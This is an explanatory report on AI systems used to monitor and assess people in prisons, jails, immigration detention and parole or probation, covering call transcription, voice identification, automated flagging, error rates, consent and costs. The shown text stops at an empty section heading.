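# AI systems used on people in prison, in detention and under supervision

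## Custody, consent and what alignment means here

Custodial institutions (prisons, jails, immigration detention authorities, parole boards and probation services) use AI to monitor the people they hold or supervise, estimate what those people will do next and write records about them. In the most ordinary case, a man in a county jail enters his identification number on a wall phone and calls his mother. They both hear a recorded message saying that the phone company records calls. Software turns what they say into text and compares it with search terms or with patterns from earlier calls. A match produces a flag, an output that marks a call, message, person or event for staff attention. Scripps News describes one such tool from the phone company Securus, which screens communications for suspicious activity and alerts human agents, who then look more closely. The jail signed the contract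 with the phone company and allows no other line, so the man and his mother can't talk by phone without being subject to the software.

Suppliers used to sell AI monitoring as an extra. The Marshall Project (2025), a news organisation that covers criminal justice, reports that many of the large prison phone companies now include it by default, so a jail that buys a phone service may get AI monitoring with it.

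### The people concerned

In the United States, a prison is a state or federal facility where people serve sentences, usually for serious crimes. A jail is a city or county facility where most people are awaiting trial, many because they cannot afford bail. Sawyer, Nam-Sonenstein and Wagner (2026) make this distinction in *Mass Incarceration*, a report from the advocacy group Prison Policy Initiative, and add that some people serve short sentences in jail. England and Wales have no separate jails, so their prisons hold both groups. Immigration detention holds non-citizens while a government decides whether to deport them or arranges their deportation. Parole is conditional release before the end of a sentence, usually decided by a board. Probation is supervision in the community under conditions set by a court, often in place of custody. In England and Wales, the Probation Service also supervises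 people after they leave prison. Someone who breaks the conditions of release may be returned to custody, which is called revocation, or recall in the UK.

Sawyer and colleagues count nearly 2 million people held in the US. State and federal prisons held 1,254,200 people at the end of 2023, according to the Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Prisoners in 2023* (2025). Local jails held 667,700 on an average day in 2024 and recorded 7.9 million admissions over the year, according to the Bureau's *Jail Inmates in 2024* (2026). Immigration detention is much smaller, and its population changes fast. Using government records released through a lawsuit, Adam J. Sawyer's *ICE Detention Charts, Updated* (2026) counted 65,861 people in the custody of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) on 5 August 2026, down from a peak of 71,078 in January. TRAC's *Immigration Detention Quick Facts*, a running tally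 of official data, reported that 70.6 percent of people in ICE detention in July had no criminal conviction.

People under supervision outnumber people in custody. *Probation and Parole in the United States, 2024* (Kaeble, 2026) reports that 3,681,900 adults, or one in 73, were on probation or parole at the end of 2024. Of these, 3,030,500 were on probation and 663,800 on parole, with a few on both. According to TRAC, ICE monitored another 183,181 people outside detention in July 2026. Many people also return to custody from supervision. Among people who left parole in 2024 and whose reason for leaving is known, 29 percent went back to incarceration (Kaeble, 2026).

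The Ministry of Justice's *Offender management* (2026) statistics put the prison population of England and Wales at 87,712 on 30 September 2026. Three months earlier, the ministry counted 241,119 people on the probation caseload. That caseload includes 79,237 pre-release cases, people still in prison whom probation staff already work with, so adding the two figures would count many people twice.

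### What each party wants

A person in custody wants calls to go through at a price the family can pay, and does not want an innocent remark to end up on file. But that person also has to live in the building, and an accurate warning of an assault may protect people in custody more than anyone else. They may therefore have reasons to support monitoring as well as to oppose it.

Families often pay to stay in contact with people in prison. Yael Eiger, a University of Washington researcher who taught in prisons in Washington state, told UW News that senders pay for each message even when the prison blocks it, and that one in three families with a member in prison goes into debt from the cost of staying in touch (*Why the technology used by incarcerated people is 'inefficient, unusable, frustrating'*, 2026). Sawyer and colleagues cite an estimate that 113 million US adults, or 45 percent, have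 an immediate family member who has spent at least one night in prison or jail.

Staff want to go home unhurt and to get few enough alerts that they can check each one. Victims may want the system to catch threats or attempts to reach them through a relative's phone, and some will want to know that a parole board has examined the case carefully. The institution wants order, decisions it can defend if something goes wrong, and lower staffing costs. The public wants safety at a tolerable cost, and it has an interest in how people fare after release, since nearly all of them return to the community.

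The supplier, the company, nonprofit or government team that builds or runs the system, wants the contract and may also want the data. *An AI Model from Securus Aims to Expand Phone Call Monitoring*, in which the campaign site Prison Phone Justice summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, says that Securus began building AI tools in 2023 from its own recordings of prison calls and used seven years of calls from Texas prisons to build one of the models.

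The interests of the parties on this list overlap a good deal. None of them wants a stabbing, and hardly any gain from a badly transcribed call. But suppliers build for the institution, because it signs the contract. Eiger, Migineishvili and colleagues (2026), in *The System Will Choose Security Over Humanity Every Time*, conclude that companies design prison technology with prisons as the main stakeholders. They interviewed twelve people who had been in prison and five relatives, recruited through advocacy organisations and then through the participants' own contacts. A sample like that is good for learning what the technology is like to live with, but poor for learning how common any problem is. The way the products are marketed does support their conclusion about design, though. Eiger also visited a trade exhibition where companies pitch to prison and police officials. She told UW News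 that one exhibit was a booth in which a person in custody talks with an AI chatbot rather than a caseworker. A prison short of caseworkers might reasonably be pleased with that, but the person in the booth may have wanted somebody with the authority to fix a problem.

### Two ways to be misaligned

Alignment is the degree to which a system's behavior matches the goals and interests it ought to serve. With a chess program or a spam filter, it is fairly easy to say whose goals those are, because the user and the buyer are usually the same person or want the same thing. In custody, the user and the buyer are different people with different aims, and a system can go wrong in two separate ways.

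An AI system can fail to do what the institution wants, which is a failure of performance. It might flag a harmless joke, or give a low risk rating to someone who goes on to commit a serious assault. The system can also do what the institution wants when the institution's aim is itself the problem, which is a failure of purpose.

From outside, a monitoring system that is malfunctioning can look the same as one that is doing what its operators want. Eiger and colleagues, drawing on earlier reporting, recount that the call-monitoring product Verus flagged conversations containing the Spanish word for "lawyer" and others about cover-ups of COVID-19 in detention facilities. Those flags were errors if the facilities wanted warnings of violence, but the software worked if managers wanted to know who was talking about lawyers or complaining about the outbreak. Some of the flags may have a more benign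 explanation, since at least three states used Verus to search calls for mentions of the coronavirus in an attempt to track outbreaks, according to reporting by The Intercept that The Marshall Project cites. Even a search set up for health reasons, though, would show staff complaints about their own facility.

Failures of performance and failures of purpose need different remedies. Better transcription and training data fix a failure of performance, but they make a failure of purpose worse because they help the institution pursue the wrong aim more efficiently. Engineers can also measure performance, at least in principle, while a dispute about purpose needs someone who is entitled to challenge the institution and whom the institution must answer.

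Institutions most often give "security" as their aim, and it is hard to argue with because it is sometimes entirely right. But it can also have little evidence behind it. In 1986 a Washington state prison in Monroe allowed people to buy computers and keep them in their cells. A few years later, according to Eiger and colleagues, a new director ended the programme as a security issue while acknowledging under oath that no threat had arisen from it. One old case is little evidence of how prison directors act in general, but it shows that a stated security aim can shape policy with no incident behind it. Software built to serve such an aim would have the same weakness, however well it performed.

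Software is usually built around a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what somebody wants. Parole boards want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but nobody can observe that directly, so the builders of prediction tools use something on record, such as a new arrest. Sawyer and colleagues report that, for people convicted of violent offences, the reoffending rate is 48 percentage points higher when the proxy is rearrest than when it is a return to prison. Of people imprisoned for a violent offence, 69 percent are rearrested within five years, but only 33 percent are rearrested for another violent offence. A tool could therefore predict arrests very well and still give a board little information about the danger the board is trying to assess.

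### The corrections that custody weakens

The usual pressures on a product with unhappy users are all weaker when those users are in custody. Normally, customers leave or complain, some sue, voters punish the officials who bought the product, and newspapers embarrass its maker.

Leaving is the weakest safeguard for people in custody or under supervision. Securus and ViaPath control more than 80 percent of the US market for prison communications, according to a Prison Policy Initiative estimate that Eiger and colleagues quote. Even a market of fifty companies would not help much, because the institution chooses the provider. A person in custody can stop calling, but then loses touch with family. A person on parole who stops answering a monitoring app may be breaking a condition of release and can go back to prison for it.

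Complaints generally go to the institution that bought the system. People often do not learn why a message failed, so they may have nothing specific to complain about. Eiger gave UW News the example of a message sent to ten people that reaches one or two of them, while five copies are rejected without a reason. Dependence on the technology also discourages complaints. The people Eiger and colleagues interviewed felt powerless over the technology but also grateful for the little they had, a mixture that one of them called "technology Stockholm syndrome".

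In 2018 plaintiffs sued Securus for collecting location data, recordings and transcripts of calls from people in prison, including calls protected by attorney-client privilege. Securus settled, and the correctional facility renewed its contract, whereas a consumer company might have lost the customer. Unlike other plaintiffs, people in US prisons and jails must exhaust the institution's own grievance procedure before they bring a federal case about their conditions, under the Prison Litigation Reform Act of 1996. Eiger and colleagues note that many consumer protection safeguards do not cover them.

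Every US state except Maine and Vermont bars people from voting while they are in prison for a felony, and UK law excludes nearly all convicted prisoners. People in immigration detention are not citizens, except for a few held by mistake. People in jail awaiting trial usually keep the right to vote but may struggle to get a ballot. The relatives of people in all these groups can vote, and 113 million adults would be a powerful bloc if they voted on this issue, but a sheriff's choice of phone company seldom decides an election.

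Publicity, the last of the five, is probably the strongest, since much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from journalists. But it depends on people knowing where a system is in use, and Securus refused to say where it was testing its newer model, according to Prison Phone Justice. It also depends on the buyer being embarrassed by the same things as the public. The Next Web's *A new AI listens to every prison call* covers a product, launched in July 2026, that works out who is speaking on a call. The supplier's web page offers to identify people "even when they don't want to be identified". Most companies would not want a reporter to find a sentence like that, but this supplier uses it as advertising, and it may appeal to the intended customer.

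### Whether consent is the right test

One reply is that custody is coercive by law. Prisoners do not agree to the locks, headcounts or searches, and a prison that needed their permission for each of these could not protect anyone. In *Turner v. Safley* (1987), the US Supreme Court held that a prison rule may restrict prisoners' constitutional rights if it is reasonably related to legitimate penological interests, meaning roughly the proper purposes of running a prison. Security measures do not normally require the prisoner's consent. Where US wiretap law requires consent to a recording, courts have generally found that a person consented by continuing to talk after hearing the warning.

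The reply is right but incomplete. If lack of consent were enough to make call monitoring wrong, it would also make locking people in cells wrong. Consent given in custody would mean little anyway, because a person who loses phone access by refusing has little choice. Eiger and colleagues obtained consent twice from each participant for an interview of about an hour, and they excluded people currently in custody to avoid putting them at risk. Research has stricter rules than security does, and few people would want prisons to adopt all of them.

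But the legal power to coerce exists only for certain purposes, and it covers some people on a recorded call much better than others. The mother in the opening example has no sentence to serve. Most people in US jails have not been convicted of what they are held for, and immigration detention is a civil measure. The need to stop threats made by phone also doesn't justify letting a company build a commercial product from the recordings. An institution that can't rely on consent therefore has to justify a system by what it is for, whether it works, and what happens to a person when it is wrong.

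### Errors, and the systems in use

A false positive occurs when a system flags or gives a high-risk rating to someone who did not do, or would not have done, the thing predicted. A false negative occurs when it gives no flag or a low rating to someone who did it or would have done it. The base rate is how common the predicted event is among all the people or calls examined. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. When the base rate is very low, precision can be poor even if the system rarely misjudges a call, because harmless calls greatly outnumber the rest.

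A false positive harms the person in custody, who may lose phone access or a chance of release, while a false negative harms a victim, an officer or another person in custody. False positives are also harder to notice than a missed murder plot, which makes the news. A wrong flag may never come to light, particularly when the tool predicts a state of mind. In an interview reported by Scripps News, Securus's president said that its tool can spot "when crimes are being thought about or contemplated". If no crime follows, the supplier can say that the flag prevented one, and the person flagged has no easy way to show otherwise.

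The systems differ in the data they use and in who acts on the results. In the table, "voiceprint" means a numerical profile of a voice, used to recognise the speaker in other recordings.

| Kind of system | Input | Output | Who acts on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call and message monitoring | Phone and video calls, texts, emails | Transcripts and flags | Supplier's analysts, prison or jail investigators |
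| Speaker identification | Recorded voices | Voiceprints and a likely name for each speaker | Prison or jail investigators |
| Reoffending risk scores | Criminal record, age, interview answers | A number or band for the chance of reoffending | Parole boards, probation and detention officers |
| Violence prediction and detection | Incident records, camera footage | Ratings of people, live alerts | Prison managers and officers on the wing |
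| Supervision technology | Location signals, selfies, check-in calls | Alerts about a possible breach of conditions | Probation, parole or immigration officers |
| Record-writing and chat tools | Recorded meetings, case files, typed or spoken questions | Notes, summaries and replies | Caseworkers, and anyone who later relies on the file |

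## How prison calls are recorded, transcribed and flagged

A monitored call goes through about six steps. The phone system records it, and software turns the speech into text. A second program may compare the voices with stored voiceprints to identify the speakers. Then a keyword list or a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, flags passages of interest. A staff member reviews them, and the institution decides whether to act. A mistake at one step usually passes to the next unmarked.

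One company may run all of these steps or only some. The Federal Bureau of Prisons, which runs the US federal prisons, has hired two companies. Securus will provide phones, tablets and video calls, according to ISE Magazine's *Securus to Deploy Secure Communications Infrastructure Across Federal Bureau of Prisons*. LEO Technologies, an Austin company also known as LeoTech, will do the analysis. Correctional News' *Federal Bureau of Prisons Selects Leo Technologies for 5-Year, $106 Million Contract* describes a deal for the company's Verus platform to transcribe, translate and search communications. In 2025, the bureau had asked suppliers for a system to cover its 120 institutions.

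LeoTech's Verus can work with other companies' phone systems, and its product page, *Verus AI*, lists live connections to those of Securus, ViaPath and ICSolutions. The Marshall Project's *From Surveillance to Robot Guards* (2025) reports that Florida signed with LeoTech in 2023 and that Ohio, where the company had lobbied, set aside $1 million for software to transcribe and analyse every call from 2026.

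### Recording, and the calls that should be left out

Most systems record every call except those to numbers on a protected list, which should include lawyers' numbers. The protection fails if a lawyer's number is never added to the list, if the lawyer changes phones, or if someone gets a setting wrong.

Prison phone systems have often recorded privileged calls between people in custody and their lawyers. In The Intercept's *Not So Securus* (2015), Jordan Smith and Micah Lee analysed leaked records of more than 70 million Securus calls and found at least 14,000 recorded conversations of this kind. A private detention centre in Leavenworth, Kansas, also recorded such calls on a Securus system, and a federal judge found in *United States v. Carter* (2019) that prosecutors had obtained and listened to some of them. People in several other states have sued Securus over privileged calls since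 about 2020. The Marshall Project reports that the company settled some of those cases and denies recording protected calls on purpose.

The denial may well be true, but it doesn't help the person whose defence strategy was recorded. The courts don't always help either. In *United States v. Hohn* (2024), another case from Leavenworth, a federal appeals court held that a defendant must show that the prosecutors' listening damaged his case. From 1995 until then, the court had presumed the damage.

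Automatic transcription makes it more serious to wrongly record a client's call with a lawyer. In the past, probably nobody would ever have played the recording. LeoTech estimates in *Solving the real challenges facing today's agencies* that staff review under 3 percent of calls. Once software transcribes every call, the lawyer's call becomes searchable too, and anyone who searches for the client's name or the word "alibi" may find it.

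### Turning speech into text

Verus uses Amazon Transcribe, a general-purpose commercial speech-to-text service. LeoTech promises accurate text "across languages and dialects" but gives no error rate.

The standard measure is the word error rate. An evaluator compares the machine's transcript with a careful human one, counts the words the machine replaced (S), dropped (D) and added (I), and divides by the number of words actually spoken (N):

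word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

Word error rate treats all words alike. If a caller says "I'm not going to hit him" and the software drops "not", the error rate for that sentence is one in six, or 17 percent. Dropping "to" would give the same rate. A low rate is therefore good evidence that a transcript is accurate overall, but much weaker evidence that any one sentence in it is correct.

Phone calls between relatives are hard to transcribe, even for people. In *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), Xiong and colleagues at Microsoft tested professional transcribers and their own software on two sets of phone calls. When strangers discussed an assigned topic, the transcribers got 5.9 percent of words wrong and the software 5.8 percent. When friends and family talked freely, the transcribers got 11.3 percent wrong and the software 11.0 percent. Calls from prison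 are mostly between friends and family too, and they also pick up the noise of a shared room.

Dialect can affect transcription accuracy even more. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognition services from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. All five services did worse for Black speakers, getting 35 percent of their words wrong on average, compared with 19 percent for white speakers.

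Those numbers are now out of date. Amazon announced a new model for Transcribe in 2023 and said that it improved accuracy on telephone speech by 30 to 70 percent. That figure does not show whether the gap between Black and white speakers closed, because average accuracy can improve a lot while a gap remains. LeoTech or one of its customers could find out for prison calls fairly cheaply by having people transcribe a few hundred of them and comparing their transcripts with the software's.

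Debbie Loakes, a phonetician at the University of Melbourne, tested several transcription systems on one clear recording and one indistinct recording of the kind police make covertly. In results published in 2024, some systems transcribed the clear recording without a mistake, but the best system on the indistinct one, OpenAI's Whisper, got only half of the speech right. Two recordings are a very small test, and most prison calls are clearer than covert recordings. Still, the result shows that high accuracy on clear audio is little guarantee of accuracy on a bad phone line.

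Some systems also produce text when nobody has spoken. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke et al., 2024) found that about 1 percent of Whisper's transcripts of short clips contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio. Of these transcripts, 38 percent included something harmful in the invented text, such as violence that no speaker had mentioned. Invented text was more common for speakers with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke, probably because they pause more. LeoTech uses a different product, and newer models may have improved, but buyers should still test for invented text on calls with long silences and background shouting.

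Language matters at least as much, particularly in immigration detention. When OpenAI introduced Whisper in 2022, its best model had a word error rate of about 3 percent on Spanish sentences read aloud and over 100 percent on Amharic, the most widely used language of Ethiopia. The rate can pass 100 percent because added words count as errors. Verus then machine-translates the transcript, so a person who speaks a poorly supported language is exposed to errors from both programs.

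If each word in a call has an independent 10 percent chance of being transcribed wrongly, a three-word phrase will be fully correct 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). At a 19 percent error rate, that falls to 53 percent, and at 35 percent, to 27 percent. These figures are only illustrative because real errors cluster, but they show how a keyword search would miss many more real threats from people whose speech the software transcribes badly. The search may also raise more false alarms about them, because some of the wrong words will be on the keyword list.

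### Working out who is speaking

A phone system identifies callers by the identification number, or PIN, they enter. People in custody lend, sell and steal PINs, so a man who is threatening a witness can hide his identity by using someone else's.

Voice matching software reduces a stretch of speech to a voiceprint, compares it with a stored one and produces a similarity score. If the score is above a threshold, the software treats the two voices as the same person's. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, traces the idea in the industry to at least 2010, when a patent application from Global Tel Link, now ViaPath, described biometrics as a useful extra security device. By 2019, prison authorities had enrolled hundreds of thousands of people in voiceprint databases, according to *Prisons Across the United States Are Quietly Building Databases*, an investigation by The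 Intercept and The Appeal reposted by Stare Into the Lights My Pretties. New York's programme also analysed the voices of people outside prison to see who regularly spoke with more than one prisoner.

LEO Technologies launched its version, Verus Voice AI, in July 2026. According to the press release, as summarized in Correctional News' *LEO Technologies Launches Verus Voice AI Tool to Detect PIN Abuse* (2026), the tool alerts staff when the voice on a call doesn't seem to belong to the owner of the PIN, and qualified personnel must evaluate the finding before anyone acts. The product page advertises a broader use, with an invitation to "upload any voice sample and instantly search for matches across all conversations" that Stan (2026) quotes in *New AI listens to every prison call to identify speakers*. The company presents this as a way to eliminate manual verification, and elsewhere it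 advertises "Cross-Agency Voice Identification".

The press release and the product page can both be true, since staff could skip the manual work of matching voices and still review the result before punishing anyone. But they describe tasks of very different difficulty. A PIN check compares a voice with one stored voiceprint, while a search for an unknown speaker compares it with everybody's, and each comparison is another chance to be wrong.

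Suppose a system wrongly matches two different people only once in a thousand comparisons. That error rate is good for a PIN check, but a search of 300,000 voiceprints would produce about 300 wrong matches. Ranking the results by score helps if the real speaker is in the database, since the right name will probably be near the top. If the speaker isn't in it, for example because he has never been arrested, every name on the list is wrong, including the one ranked first.

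Researchers usually report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where false matches and missed matches are equally common. It depends heavily on the audio. *X-vectors* (Snyder and colleagues, 2018) reported a rate of about 6 percent on phone calls in Cantonese. *ECAPA-TDNN* (Desplanques and colleagues, 2020) reported just under 1 percent, but on YouTube clips of celebrities. Traditional phone lines cut out a voice's higher frequencies and its lowest ones, which removes some of the differences between speakers. Today's systems are very likely better than those in both papers. LEO Technologies has not published an equal error rate for its system.

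Tim Anderson, a senior vice president at the company, argued in the press release that people in custody can share, swap or be coerced into giving up a code or a phone, but not a voice. That's roughly true, but one voice can pass for another, such as a brother's, and brothers are in the same prison often enough for this to matter. In 2017 a BBC reporter's non-identical twin imitated him and, after several failed attempts, got past HSBC's voice check and into the reporter's bank account.

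Even a correct alert can point to the wrong person. Anderson's list includes coercion. When one prisoner forces another to give up his PIN, the alert appears on the victim's account, and an officer who treats PIN sharing as a simple rule violation would punish the victim.

ICE may go further than prisons have. In October 2026 it issued a request for information, which agencies use to find out what companies could supply before deciding whether to buy. *ICE seeks voice biometrics to identify detainees, outside callers* (Kimery, 2026) describes a system that would combine voice matching, video analysis and detention records to identify speakers and reconstruct what detained people had been doing. According to *ICE Plans AI Spy Tools Targeting Detainees* (Manríquez, 2026), ICE wants to build the voice profiles from millions of calls already in its archives, and the profiles would include people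 outside detention who answered the calls.

A prospective contractor asked how long ICE would keep the voice profiles. In one of 133 answers posted on 27 October, the agency replied that it had not specified a period at this stage. That is reasonable for an agency that is only gathering information, but the period matters a lot because people can change their phone number after release and can do little about their voice. The people on those archived calls heard a warning about recording, in some cases years ago, and it would have been hard for them to guess that it covered voice profiling.

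Commissioners in Alachua County, Florida, approved a new Securus contract for the county jail that leaves out voice identification. According to Alachua Chronicle's *Alachua County Commission approves new contract with Securus for jail phone calls*, the objection at the meeting was that the system would no longer alert the sheriff's office to possible witness tampering, and the office might not find out unless the victim reported the calls. This is a serious objection, because a frightened witness may not report anything, and she would be the one harmed by the tool's removal.

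### Picking out suspicious calls

The simplest way to flag calls is with a word list. LeoTech maintains what it calls a curated lexicon, and a second tool suggests related terms, including slang and misspellings. A word list is easy to check, because anyone with access can read it and see why a call was flagged. But it is crude, since it flags "I'll kill you" in a trivial quarrel and misses two people who have agreed on an innocent code word for a knife.

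Language models promise to handle both cases, since they use the surrounding conversation. Securus's model trained on seven years of Texas prison calls is one of these. James O'Donnell, who reported on it in MIT Technology Review in December 2025, wrote that the company was building others for particular states and counties and had been testing its tools for about a year. (The magazine later corrected the article to make clear that Securus does not contract with ICE facilities.)

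Securus has not said publicly how it trained the Texas model to recognise a planned crime. If the examples came from past investigations, the model learned what investigators used to look for, and a call that nobody listened to would count as innocent in that training data, even if it contained a plot. Slang also varies from place to place, so a model that works on men in Texas state prisons may do worse on women in a county jail in Maine. Careful testing at each new site would show whether it does.

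These systems also look for a wide range of things. LeoTech's *Texas Department of Information Resources (DIR) Contract*, a listing for public buyers in Texas, covers notifications about past or potential crimes, mental health crises, threats to officers and facilities, and sexual abuse under the Prison Rape Elimination Act. Correctional News reports that the Federal Bureau of Prisons also asked suppliers for risk-based scoring, but the outlet's description of the final contract mentions only transcription, translation, search and analysis.

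Flagging suicide risk is much easier to justify as a service to the caller than flagging gossip about an officer. The same software does both, so even if a budget request emphasises suicide risk, the money will also pay for flagging gossip.

In August 2026, New Orleans sheriff Michelle Woodfork signed a contract with Bancroft Global, whose AI will monitor calls from the parish jail. Ten people had escaped from the jail the year before. Woodfork says the system will provide information about criminal networks and help find corrupt deputies who smuggle contraband, according to WRNO's *OPSO To Use AI System At Jail To Monitor Inmates' Communications* (2026). People in custody might welcome the search for corrupt deputies, since a deputy who sells drugs or phones inside has power over them that no rule limits.

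RFE/RL's *Во ФСИН предложили использовать ИИ для анализа разговоров заключённых* reports that officials at Russia's Federal Penitentiary Service proposed in October 2026 to have AI analyse prisoners' conversations, with algorithms that could detect signs of aggression. Aggression is harder to define than a plan to pass drugs through a visitor. Someone angry with a landlord or a lawyer may sound aggressive without threatening anyone, while someone arranging an assault may be calm. Russia also imprisons people for political speech, so it matters whose anger the system would report.

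A trial in England and Wales applied similar analysis to messages from phones that staff had confiscated from prisoners. The software searched more than eight million messages from 33,000 phones, according to Dunton (2025), in *AI for all*. The Ministry of Justice says that people use illicit phones for gang activity, drug trafficking and intimidation, and that the phones are a major source of violence.

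Searching a seized phone is easier to justify than analysing every call, because having the phone is already an offence and staff are examining evidence of it. But many people smuggle in a phone to talk to their children at bedtime. The relatives they contact have heard no recorded warning, and the search includes their messages too.

### From a flag to a punishment

Every supplier promises that a person will review what the software finds. LeoTech's promise is the firmest: "Investigators make every decision." On the same product page, the company also advertises AI agents that plan and carry out multi-step investigative tasks on their own, at all hours. If both statements are true, investigators make their decisions about calls, connections and summaries that the software has already selected, and they will seldom see what it left out.

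How a reviewer checks a flag matters more than whether there is a reviewer. A reviewer can catch a bad transcript by playing the recording from a few minutes before the flagged words, but not by reading a summary. How far officials defer to a machine's advice is a separate problem, which matters most for risk scores used in parole and detention.

A person who listens to a call may also misunderstand it. Jones and colleagues, in *Testifying While Black* (2019), played sentences in African American English to 27 court reporters in Philadelphia, all certified as at least 95 percent accurate. The reporters transcribed about 40 percent of the sentences wrong in some way. When asked to paraphrase what they had heard, they were wrong two-thirds of the time.

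*Language and Linguistics on Trial* (2016), by John Rickford and Sharese King, describes a transcription error in a jail call. The caller said, "He come tell 'bout I'm gonna take the TV," which in his dialect meant that another man had been talking about taking it. The police transcript had "I'm gonna take the TV". This error, made by a person, turned a report of somebody else's plan into something close to a confession. A model that checks such transcripts for planned crimes would likely flag the call.

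It is hard to find publicly documented cases in which someone was punished because a machine misread a prison call. The closest well-known case happened outside prison. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian construction worker after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" in Arabic as "attack them" in Hebrew. They released him a few hours later, after someone who could read Arabic looked at the post. It helped him that the post was public and anyone could check it.

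A person in a prison disciplinary hearing often has no access to the recording, which stays with the institution. The standard of proof is also low. In *Superintendent v. Hill* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that a prison may take away time earned towards early release if "some evidence" supports the decision, so one transcript could be enough. Biometric Update's *LEO Technologies extends prison surveillance from calls to voices, faces, and behavior* points out that a voice match could also affect where a person lives in the prison or lead to a criminal investigation. A person moved to another wing because of a flag may never learn about the flag, so the scarcity of known cases is weak evidence that harm is rare.

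### What the suppliers say they have prevented

Securus's president, Kevin Elder, told MIT Technology Review that the company's monitoring had helped disrupt human trafficking and gang activity and identify staff who brought in contraband. The company gave the magazine no example of a case that the new AI models had uncovered. Recordings have helped solve crimes for decades, so Elder may be right about monitoring in general, but how much the AI contributes is unknown.

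LeoTech says Verus played a critical role in investigating two 2019 abductions in Alabama. The victims, Kamille "Cupcake" McKinney, who was three, and Aniah Blanchard, who was nineteen, had both been killed. If the claim is accurate, Verus did something valuable, and few people would object to investigators searching calls in cases like these. But the searches came after the crimes, when police knew what they were looking for. That is much easier than searching millions of ordinary conversations for signs of a crime not yet committed.

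The company also reports more than 33,000 "notable incidents" among more than a billion calls. It doesn't define a notable incident, and the web page that gives these figures still contains placeholder text. *The Verus Platform* (Coulter, 2026), an article that LEO Technologies paid for, mentions improvements in investigative efficiency in Oklahoma and quotes a former head of Alabama's prisons who calls the PIN alerts a game changer. The article cites no outside evaluation.

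No independent study appears to have measured how many of these companies' flags are correct or how many assaults their products have prevented. The New Orleans contract is new, ICE has bought nothing yet and the Russian plan is only a proposal, so none of them has results to check. The Ministry of Justice reported how many messages its software had analysed but, in Dunton's account, not how many crimes the software had found or how often it was wrong. An agency could test such a product by turning on its flags at some prisons before others, in random order, and comparing assaults, overdoses and contraband finds. The Federal Bureau of Prisons would be well suited to this because it has more than 100 institutions.

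### One million calls

Suppose people in a prison system make a million calls and plan a crime in 100 of them. Suppose also that the software flags 90 percent of those 100 calls and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest. Both rates are better than any the suppliers have published.

| | Calls | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime planned | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| No crime planned | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
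| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

Of the 10,089 flags, 90 are correct, a precision of 0.9 percent, or one in 112. The software correctly leaves 99 percent of harmless calls unflagged, but a flagged call is very likely to be harmless if nothing else is known about it. For half of the flags to be correct, the software would have to wrongly flag no more than about one harmless call in 11,000.

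The assumed base rate of 100 in a million may be too high. LeoTech's own totals imply about 33 notable incidents per million calls. If that were the true rate and the software performed equally well, about one flag in 340 would be correct. The true rate could be higher than that, since LeoTech can count only the incidents that somebody noticed.

Institutions can reasonably reply that staff can't listen to every call, and the flag only decides which ones they hear first. If staff review 3 percent of a million calls at random, they play 30,000 calls and should expect to find three of the 100 plots. If they play only the flagged calls, they hear a third as many calls and find 90. (Real investigators don't choose at random, so they would find more than three without the software, but probably far fewer than 90.) LeoTech's totals imply an average call of around four minutes, so playing the flagged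 calls would take about 700 hours, which a large prison system could manage. Flagging can be worthwhile even if very few flags are correct, as long as checking them is quick and a wrong flag has no consequences for the caller.

Someone has to listen to the recording before the prison acts against the person. This rules out systems that act automatically, such as one in a Global Tel Link patent described by EFF, which would disconnect a caller whose voice it did not recognise as authorised. It also requires enough staff to listen to the calls. A prison that buys the software because it is short of officers may not have 700 hours to spare, and its staff will be tempted to trust the summary instead.

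Staff also can't assume a call is safe because the system didn't flag it, since ten plots in the example go unflagged. The software could make a man who seemed desperate less safe if an officer who would once have watched him now waits for the system to report a suicide risk.

Wrong flags also need to be deleted. LeoTech, however, advertises that an agency can change phone companies without losing "transcripts, alerts or case history".

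The company's dashboard, Verus ION, can combine alerts from calls with health records and financial transactions, according to Coulter. If an alert stays on file after an investigator dismisses it, it becomes a record rather than a suggestion about which call to play first.

False flags add up over time. Someone who makes two calls a day makes 730 in a year, and at a false alarm rate of 1 percent would collect about seven false flags. Someone whose accent or slang the software handles badly would collect more. An investigator who finds a dozen alerts in that person's file could easily mistake repeated transcription errors for a pattern of behaviour.

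## Who pays for call monitoring and who gains from the recordings

In most US prisons and jails, a supplier with an exclusive contract charges people in custody and their families by the minute for calls. The prison or jail gets phones, recording and monitoring, often without spending its own money. Under many contracts the supplier has also paid the institution a share of what callers spend, known as a site commission. A commission can make an expensive supplier more attractive to a sheriff than a cheap one, because families pay the higher price and the jail collects part of it.

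The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, now caps what suppliers can charge for prison calls at 11 cents a minute, though many prisons charge less. At the cap, a 15-minute call costs $1.65, or about $600 a year if made daily. Families also buy video calls, which have a higher cap, and messages, which have none. In *The FCC Capped Rates on Prison Phone Calls*, an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Wiener (2024) describes paying 25 cents for each short message to a friend in an Oregon prison, who then pays by the minute to read it.

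### How much of the rate goes on security

The FCC sets its rate caps by collecting cost figures from the phone companies and, roughly, dividing the costs by the number of minutes. The companies reported $569.9 million in safety and security costs for 2022, according to the FCC's *Incarcerated People's Communications Services; Implementation of the Martha Wright-Reed Act* (2025). About half of that was for recording calls, monitoring them and identifying voices.

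The portion of a particular call's price that pays for security is harder to determine. In 2024, the FCC capped prison calls at 6 cents a minute, or 90 cents for a 15-minute call. The cap has since risen by 5 cents a minute, of which 2 cents are a fee for the institution. The other 3 cents, or 45 cents on a 15-minute call, come mainly from security costs, with smaller amounts for inflation and a change in how the FCC counts minutes. Some of the original 90 cents also paid for security, so 45 cents is only a rough guide to the total.

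### From the 2024 caps to the 2025 caps

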